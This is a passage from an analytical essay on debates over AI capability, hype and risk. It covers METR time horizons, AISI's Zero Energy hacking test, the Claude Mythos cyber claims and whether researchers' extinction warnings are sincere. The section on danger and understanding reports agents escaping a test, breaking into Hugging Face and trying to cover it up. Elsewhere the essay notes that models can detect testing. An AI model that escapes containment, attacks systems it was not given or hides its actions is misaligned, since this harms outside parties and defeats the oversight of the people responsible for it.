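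The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared the same month. Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply objects that some of the puzzles had no solution, that some answers were too long for the models to write out, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. It recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a program that generates the moves.

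The objection about length matters because small errors add up. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, will finish without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time. Fifteen disks take at least 32,767 moves, and the same model will almost never succeed. We would therefore expect the success rate to collapse to zero for a model that can apply the method but occasionally makes a mistake, as well as for one that has no method.

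The failure still matters, because anyone who wants an agent to carry out a thousand steps needs it to do so reliably, whatever the reason for its mistakes. But the result is weak evidence for a fundamental limit on reasoning, and models have improved a lot since June 2025. A better test would use only puzzles that have solutions, and ask for both the list of moves and a program that produces them. A model that could write the program but not the list would have trouble carrying out many steps. If it failed at both, the Apple team's explanation would look more likely.

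### Is prediction what the system does, or what it is?

The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks the word "autocomplete" fits only the first stage of training. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, she shows what that stage produces by running GPT-2 without post-training. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", the model continued the sentence with a claim about "the first president ever to resign under fire" instead of answering. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as more text to continue. Current chatbots try to follow such instructions, which is why Piper argues that it is false to call them next-token predictors.

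One of her readers replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader wrote that post-training shifts the probabilities, but that almost all the information in the model comes from pretraining.

The reader and Piper are talking about different things. The reader is right about how the system produces its output, as anyone can confirm by reading the code. Piper is also right that post-training replaces the target, so the most probable token is no longer an estimate of what some person would have written next. But her demonstration is weaker than it looks because GPT-2 is also very small and old, as she partly admits. A much larger model might answer her question without post-training if it were first shown a few example questions with answers.

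That suggests a way to settle the remaining disagreement. Piper believes that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages, while her reader says almost all the information comes from pretraining. Researchers could test one large model on the same problems before and after post-training, giving the earlier version a few examples to help it. The remaining gap in performance would be a fair estimate of what post-training adds.

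In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that AI predicts the next token but denies that this matters. He argues that people confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem is not thinking about either. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, brains also learn by constantly predicting what they will sense next. On that theory, a child learns to do real addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

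He also cites another Anthropic study, which examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line with numbers that trace a helix in six dimensions, and it compares that position with the line's expected length by an operation like rotation. Training for next-token prediction produced this method without anyone designing it, and nobody could have learned of it from a description of the training.

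Alexander's argument shows that learning by prediction doesn't rule out thinking, but not that the system does think. Similar training could produce many different mechanisms, and he acknowledges that some of the differences between brains and language models might be important. His comparison also depends on a theory of the brain that not everyone accepts, though the point about evolution does not.

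Two other replies point out that reducing a model to its mechanism need not stop at tokens. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) observes that a determined reductionist could say that language models don't even predict words and only crunch numbers. If that description leaves out something important, "just next-token prediction" may too. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026) makes the same point about people, who could be described as just collections of atoms. These comparisons work against anyone who treats a description of the mechanism as the whole argument. They don't show what a particular model can do, because the same point applies to a pocket calculator.

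*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) uses the term "Justaism" for claims that a model is "just" something simple, made without specifying which critical capacity it lacks or giving evidence that it lacks it. This is a fair criticism of most people who call models autocomplete. It is less fair to Bender and Koller, who identified a missing connection between words and what speakers intend, and argued that training on text alone could not supply it.

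When a critic says that language models lack a specific capacity, researchers can often test the claim. The rhyme experiments are evidence against the reasonable guess that models cannot look more than one word ahead, for at least some models. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that models only repeat what they have seen, because it made legal moves after an opening missing from its training data. The claim that models learn shortcuts that will fail on unfamiliar problems has held up better, because Vafa and colleagues found networks that do this. Researchers can check for it in any new system by choosing problems for which the familiar shortcuts give the wrong answer.

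The claim that "there is nobody in there" is harder to test. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common kinds of argument that language models have no minds, and finds that both tend to assume their conclusions. Experiments on activations can't settle the question until people agree on what a mind would have to do or contain.

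## What current systems can do, and whether the claims for them are inflated

Bender and other critics say that AI is weaker than its makers advertise. Researchers can test this without settling what goes on inside a neural network, by setting problems, marking the answers and comparing the results with the makers' claims. By December 2026 they had done so in mathematics, hacking, programming and office work, and the systems did far better where a computer could check the answer than where a person had to judge it.

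### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics leaves little room for exaggeration, because software can check a proof. Lean, a widely used proof checker, requires the whole argument to be written in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Any gap makes the proof fail, however persuasive it looks. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant to solve.

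On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that five outside experts accepted the proof the next month. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November. Also on 26 October, OpenAI published a Lean proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November it released a Lean-checked disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and a solution to a famous problem about linear programming. The researcher Sophie Huiberts called these the two big open problems in optimisation.

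A chatbot cannot get a long formal proof right just by chance, because one bad step would invalidate it. Yet Bender has said that chance is the only reason a chatbot's output is ever correct.

The disputes over these results are mostly about credit. The experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. The Los Angeles Times reports that a mathematician who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, essentially accused OpenAI of plagiarism after it announced a solution. OpenAI denied this, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from his team's use of its products had helped improve its models. If a model got the main idea from people, it did less by itself than the announcement suggests, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

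A company also chooses which successes to publish, so a list of solved problems does not give a success rate. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company had been putting open problems to its models for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results began only when it moved to one particular model. This suggests that the models improved, since the company had already been trying.

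### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to pass. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, Zero Energy contained no planted route for an attacker. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI gave them only the objective of gaining administrator control of the research department's computers.

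OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved a cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Mathur also describes a set-up error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's own protections, and that nobody was watching for intruders. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. So the test is a poor guide to how often a model could break into a working company from outside, though it is much better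 evidence of a change between one generation of models and the next.

It also bears on the worry that models rely on shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar problems. There was no planted route to find, so the models had to work out how the defences behaved. They tried things, used the results to choose what to try next, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations. The model had control of the network, whether or not what it did is called "reasoning".

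Results on real software are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the company's "hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" ones. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similarly mixed conclusion from the AISI result. He said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

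### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the "50%-time horizon" as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

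| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's range runs from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left to show where it would fail. In November 2026 METR published a harder set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

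Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. He is right that an employer would want a higher rate. Even at 80 percent, a job of five such tasks in a row would succeed only about a third of the time, unless someone caught the errors in between. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unlike real work. A computer scores them, they involve no colleagues or competitors, and mistakes are penalized in only a few. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were too similar to its own staff.

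METR used broadly the same kind of test throughout, so none of this explains away the trend, but it does affect what the hours mean. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the benchmark with data that two companies released about their own staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, models were 80 percent successful on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted the figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Projections from the benchmark were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

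Some of this gap comes from how METR measures time. It times generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR rates at an hour might therefore take an OpenAI engineer six minutes. That still leaves a factor of three or four, probably because real requests are messy.

METR's own researchers have found the same weakness. In March 2026 they reported in METR's *Notes* that about half of the code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests would not have been accepted by the people who maintain the software. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried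 six models on work that its own employees do. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of ability, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A system that is less capable than an employee can still help one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in eight. This was a small pilot with a single task, and a program's speed is easy to measure, so the result is weak evidence about work that needs judgement. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference arose because better programmers chose the better model.

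### The loss curve

The pretraining loss described in the previous section is another measure that does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, that is like raising the probability given to the correct next token from 37 percent to 47 percent.

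That sounds modest, but loss is hard to translate into ability. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the task length rose from four minutes to about six hours. Post-training and written-out reasoning must account for most of that gain, and neither affects pretraining loss. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also falls, and he too notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

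The recent acceleration might not last. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to help from AI itself. In a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. The explanation hardly matters for the narrower question of whether progress has stalled. Critics who expected pretraining to stop yielding better models have so far been wrong.

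### Confident mistakes

Better models still make things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and counts how often they guess instead of admitting that they do not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", which is different from the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent would mean about 18 wrong answers and 12 admissions of ignorance.

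Eighteen confident errors in 100 would be a lot for someone relying on the answers, especially as the errors look the same as correct answers. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about this in 2021, and the warning has proved largely correct. But the rate varies widely between models. In October the same firm measured 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. All of these models write one token at a time, so that method cannot be the cause of the confident errors. Developers seem able to train much of the guessing out, though a low rate does not mean that a model can answer more questions correctly.

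Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that bad code is not the explanation. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Writing code may never have been the slowest part of making software that people want, since somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide whether the software is worth building.

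### Claude Mythos Preview

The argument about hype was most specific in April 2026, over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic reported that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had combined several flaws into a single attack. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. The initial group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*.

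Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The critic did not doubt all the results, but outsiders could not test the model, and it was unclear how much people had helped it. Sceptics soon had a better argument, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe followed, even though AISI's tests found it about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin replied to people who thought his video about Mythos was too alarmist, and put the chance that they were right at 50/50.

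In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means using the flaw to make the software do something its owner does not want. An attacker needs to do both, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks for exploiting flaws into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. The earlier disagreement arose partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also too nearly solved to show a difference. Epoch took some of its scores from the companies' own publications, so the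 index is not fully independent, but AISI's tests also put the later version ahead.

Mythos's ability to find flaws was harder to assess. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. This is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it looks, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The start-up AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The leader of curl's maintainers saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

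To separate the model's skill from the effect of spending, someone would need to give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same unexamined code, then count the real flaws each found. Without such a comparison, Epoch concluded that Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws but not clearly better at finding them. It thought the main improvements were that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at picking out the flaws that mattered, which saves a security team a lot of time.

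Anthropic was right about half of its claim and may have exaggerated the other half. The critics were right to ask for conditions and comparisons, but those who dismissed the whole announcement were wrong. The absence of a disaster after GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about either model's ability, because a disaster also requires an attacker who gets past the safeguards and a target that has not yet patched its software.

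### Ability is not impact

The most persuasive moderate view is that AI is getting much more capable but that this will not change the world quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took time. They distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products, and both from adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A hospital has to test a diagnostic tool, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, and a better model does not speed this up much.

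Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little for decades after electricity arrived, because they put motors into buildings designed around a single steam engine. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how little people were using AI. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

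In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that the large economic effects will take decades, that benchmark scores will improve much faster than practical usefulness, and that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI. On safety, they argue that nobody would hand a system important decisions until it had handled less important ones well, so a badly flawed system would fail early, when little was at stake. They would rather make society resilient to AI's failures and misuse than try to control who has the technology. In later writing they clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. In a joint article with forecasters who expect much faster change, they agreed that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

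Their economic prediction has done well so far. AI has advanced most in programming, and even there releases rose far less than coding activity. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The effects on young workers are less clear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. France's central bank found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in their total number of jobs. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. None of these findings looks like the sudden replacement of human labour. Together, they could reflect a real effect of AI on beginners or a weak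 job market that happened to hit the same occupations.

Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by the models' failures on METR's open-ended tasks, which his theory predicted. The theory did not predict their results in mathematics nearly as well, but this is not strong evidence against it, because a proof has little economic impact until someone finds a use for it.

The theory is weaker where users need nobody's permission. Hospitals adopt new software slowly because they answer to patients, regulators and courts, but a criminal gang answers to none of them. Haigh expects openly available models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, and advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. Many will not manage that. Slow diffusion then reduces safety, because attackers can adopt the tools faster than the people they attack. Project Glasswing was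 an attempt to give defenders a head start, which is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although it also depended on restricting access to the model.

AI companies are the other exception, since they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. METR investigated this at Anthropic and concluded, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that ability was advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help probably accounted for most of the difference. Anthropic removed some of the key evidence from the published report. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic may instead have had the same one-off gain as OpenAI, whose progress doubled in speed a year earlier, in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length.

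If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace of progress should keep increasing, so the test will be whether it doubles again. A one-off gain would leave progress fast but steady. An earlier experiment suggests that AI's help with AI development was still limited in mid-2026. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task that volunteers had been working on for two years. The two best models achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Those models are already out of date, and volunteers had used up the easy improvements before they started.

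### Whether danger requires understanding

A system that can break into a simulated company doesn't need to know what its words mean to cause harm, even if it is "autocomplete". Harm depends on what a system can do and what it is directed at. That direction can come from a criminal, a careless instruction, or an aim that training produced by accident. A biological virus understands nothing and can still kill millions of people. Marcus makes the same point about Mythos: "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm!"

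The comparison with a virus is limited, because a virus does not choose a new approach when the first one fails. A critic could reply that a system without understanding will be brittle, and that people will be able to outwit it as soon as something unexpected happens. This is a good reply, and it is a claim about ability. If lack of understanding makes a system fail in unfamiliar situations, tests such as Zero Energy will reveal the failures. A system that copes anyway is no less dangerous to its victims, even if the critic is right that it understands nothing.

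In one respect, a lack of understanding makes a capable system more dangerous. A person told to get a result "whatever it takes" knows that this does not permit burglary. A system that follows the words without understanding what the speaker wants may do things that no one intended, and a more capable system will succeed at more of them.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test and broke into the Hugging Face website. Outside researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up.

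Ajeya Cotra, one of those researchers, saw a loss of control. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worried that future agents would hide their tracks better. The Los Angeles Times column instead blames careless handlers and argues that the agents remained under human control throughout. OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the attack. The column quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who calls talk of rogue agents escaping from cages a misleading metaphor and blames the people "who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

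Mitchell is right that agents cannot be held responsible for anything, and that calling them rogue can make a company's negligence sound like bad luck. But carelessness explains only how the agents got the opportunity to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not ask them to carry out the attack or conceal it, so it is hard to see how they were still under control. Cotra's percentage errs in the opposite direction, because nobody knows how far away a takeover is or how to measure the distance. Big Technology takes a middle position, treating the incident as a glimpse of what people fear but calling numerical odds of extinction guesswork.

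Even if careless handlers were to blame, the incident is worrying, because safety would then depend on every company setting up every test properly. The Nation reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that flawed systems will fail before anyone trusts them with much. The agents did fail early, as the theory predicts, and the damage was limited, but the failure involved Hugging Face's systems, which no one had meant to give them access to.

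## Whether the warnings are explained by the interests of those who give them

On 8 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He moved because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. When he resigned, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

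Coxon wrote in a post that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

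Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. But he also wrote that the risk from present models is low, according to TheWrap (2026). He is worried about a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, so his estimate is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

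Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, added that the more senior people at AI companies are, the more concerned they tend to be. He said they keep developing AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible developers. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, also said he saw a meaningful risk.

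Officials in Washington were less receptive. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Within days, Senator Sanders introduced a bill to police AI. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the leading companies to slow down together, and Altman agreed within hours.

### Two readings of the timing

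People who suspect the warning was a sales pitch point to its timing and to financial ties. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the warning drew attention away from a rival's success. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Townhall notes that the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs donations by Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon had also received a 2022 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor.

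Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anyone who wants the public to hear a warning might give a newspaper an interview first. Arranging one usually takes more than a day, so OpenAI's announcement probably did not prompt the resignation. The money is a real connection, but Tallinn co-founded a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed. His worry about AI may have led him to invest in Anthropic, rather than the reverse.

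A more plausible version of this objection does not require a plot. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. On this account, Coxon meant what he said, and the companies then used the attention to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed investors.

The best evidence for Coxon's sincerity is that he left Anthropic after four months, when employees must stay six to own any of the shares the company has promised them. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He was worried that the pressure to race would make Anthropic cut corners later, and that models can now detect when someone is testing them. But he also said he had not seen the company compromise on safety, which someone trying to create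 the biggest possible scandal would probably have left out.

He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest. But he accused OpenAI too, and a slowdown would probably make those shares less valuable. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can also be rewarded with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. It also argues that the warnings are terrible marketing for the companies, because politicians respond by calling for pauses. It expected the episode to hurt the planned share sales.

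That forecast looks doubtful. In mid-November Anthropic completed the biggest initial public offering in history. This shows that a company can survive its own researchers' talk of extinction, so we cannot assume that such talk is against its interests. It does not show that the warnings helped, since the company's revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, which gave investors reason enough to buy.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

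A listener can weigh a warning without deciding whether the speaker is honest, by asking how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, uses that ratio to calculate how much the warning should change the listener's estimate of the danger. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the risk from AI is serious. She then hears a warning from someone who would give it 90 percent of the time if the risk were serious. If *f* is how often the same person would warn anyway, her new belief should be:

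(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × *f*)

Of 1,000 imagined worlds, 50 contain a serious risk, and the speaker warns in 45 of those. If the speaker has something to sell and would also warn in 60 percent of the 950 safe worlds, that adds 570 false warnings. So 45 of the 615 warnings are correct, and a warning should raise Maya's estimate of the chance of a serious risk from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

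Now suppose that the speaker stands to lose a lot by giving the warning, so that only 10 percent of such people would give it in a safe world. There would then be 95 false warnings and 45 correct ones, so 45 of 140 warnings would be correct. Maya's belief should rise to about 32 percent, although both speakers used the same words.

| How often the speaker would warn if the risk were not serious | Maya's belief after the warning |
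|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 32% |

Even in the worst case in the table, where the speaker would have given the warning anyway, it gives Maya no reason to think the danger is more or less likely. Yet many people hear that a chief executive profits from fear and wrongly conclude that there is nothing to be afraid of.

It is also easy to set *f* too low for people like Coxon. Giving up money is good evidence that someone means what they say, but sincere people can be wrong, and *f* has to include those who are. People who already fear AI are more likely to apply to Anthropic, as Coxon did, and they work there among others who share the fear. Some of them would probably resign in alarm even if the risk were small. If Maya thinks 30 percent would, her estimate should end at 14 percent, not 32.

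Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. With *f* at 10 percent, a second, fully independent warning would raise Maya's estimate from 32 percent to about 81 percent. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company and could see much of the same evidence. If one of them has misread it, the others may well have too, so Hubinger's agreement should raise Maya's estimate much less than Coxon's resignation did.

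### People who had nothing to sell

The idea that a machine might escape human control is much older than the companies that sell chatbots. I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed superintelligence among the threats to human survival in a 2002 paper. Bostrom published a book on it in 2014, before there were any language models worth advertising and a year before Altman and others founded OpenAI.

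So the industry did not invent the argument to sell its products. It may still have made the argument famous, since a company with billions to spend can promote an old idea that suits it. Bostrom also had an interest in the argument, since he sold a lot of books and donors who shared his concerns supported his institute at Oxford. But those rewards came after he had spent years on a subject that most academics ignored.

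Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. Their warnings are hard to explain as marketing, because both helped invent the methods behind today's AI and might be expected to defend their life's work. But saying that their invention could be the most powerful in history also makes that work sound important. Vanity might therefore lead a scientist either to warn about the technology or to defend it, and outsiders can't measure its influence.

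These cases are also hand-picked, and someone else could list famous people who aren't worried. Surveys of a whole field give a better idea of how common the worry is.

### People and companies that paid a price

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, says he gave up more than $300,000 when he left Google DeepMind in 2026. He left for a different reason than Coxon, though people sometimes mention their departures together. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he spent months trying to stop Google from selling its AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gathered about 250 colleagues' signatures, wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms, and sent it to the head of the company. Google signed a deal anyway, and he resigned.

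His sacrifice is strong evidence that he cared about weapons and surveillance. It adds almost nothing to the case that AI will cause human extinction, because he did not leave over that risk. It does weaken the common suspicion that researchers talk about the distant future to avoid objecting to what their employers do now.

Turner's story also suggests that people with nothing to sell may still not speak freely. He asked Bengio for a public statement supporting Anthropic, which was then resisting the Pentagon's demands, and Bengio's office declined. By his account, Stuart Russell agreed to help and then made no statement. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason. Professors with no shares to protect still have funding, access to officials and limited political goodwill to lose.

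Companies can also accept losses. In September, Sacks challenged them to slow down without waiting for Washington, and they have since partly done so. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and held back a release after poor results in safety tests. These delays cost money and give rivals time, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay. They are not conclusive, because a company might also delay a model that would embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits.

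Other behaviour fits less well with the warnings. Anthropic said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. That is a small share for a company whose senior researchers fear human extinction, although some safety work depends more on people than on computing power. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic also refused to give its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, even though Amodei wants the law to require outside testing.

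### What the companies ask of governments

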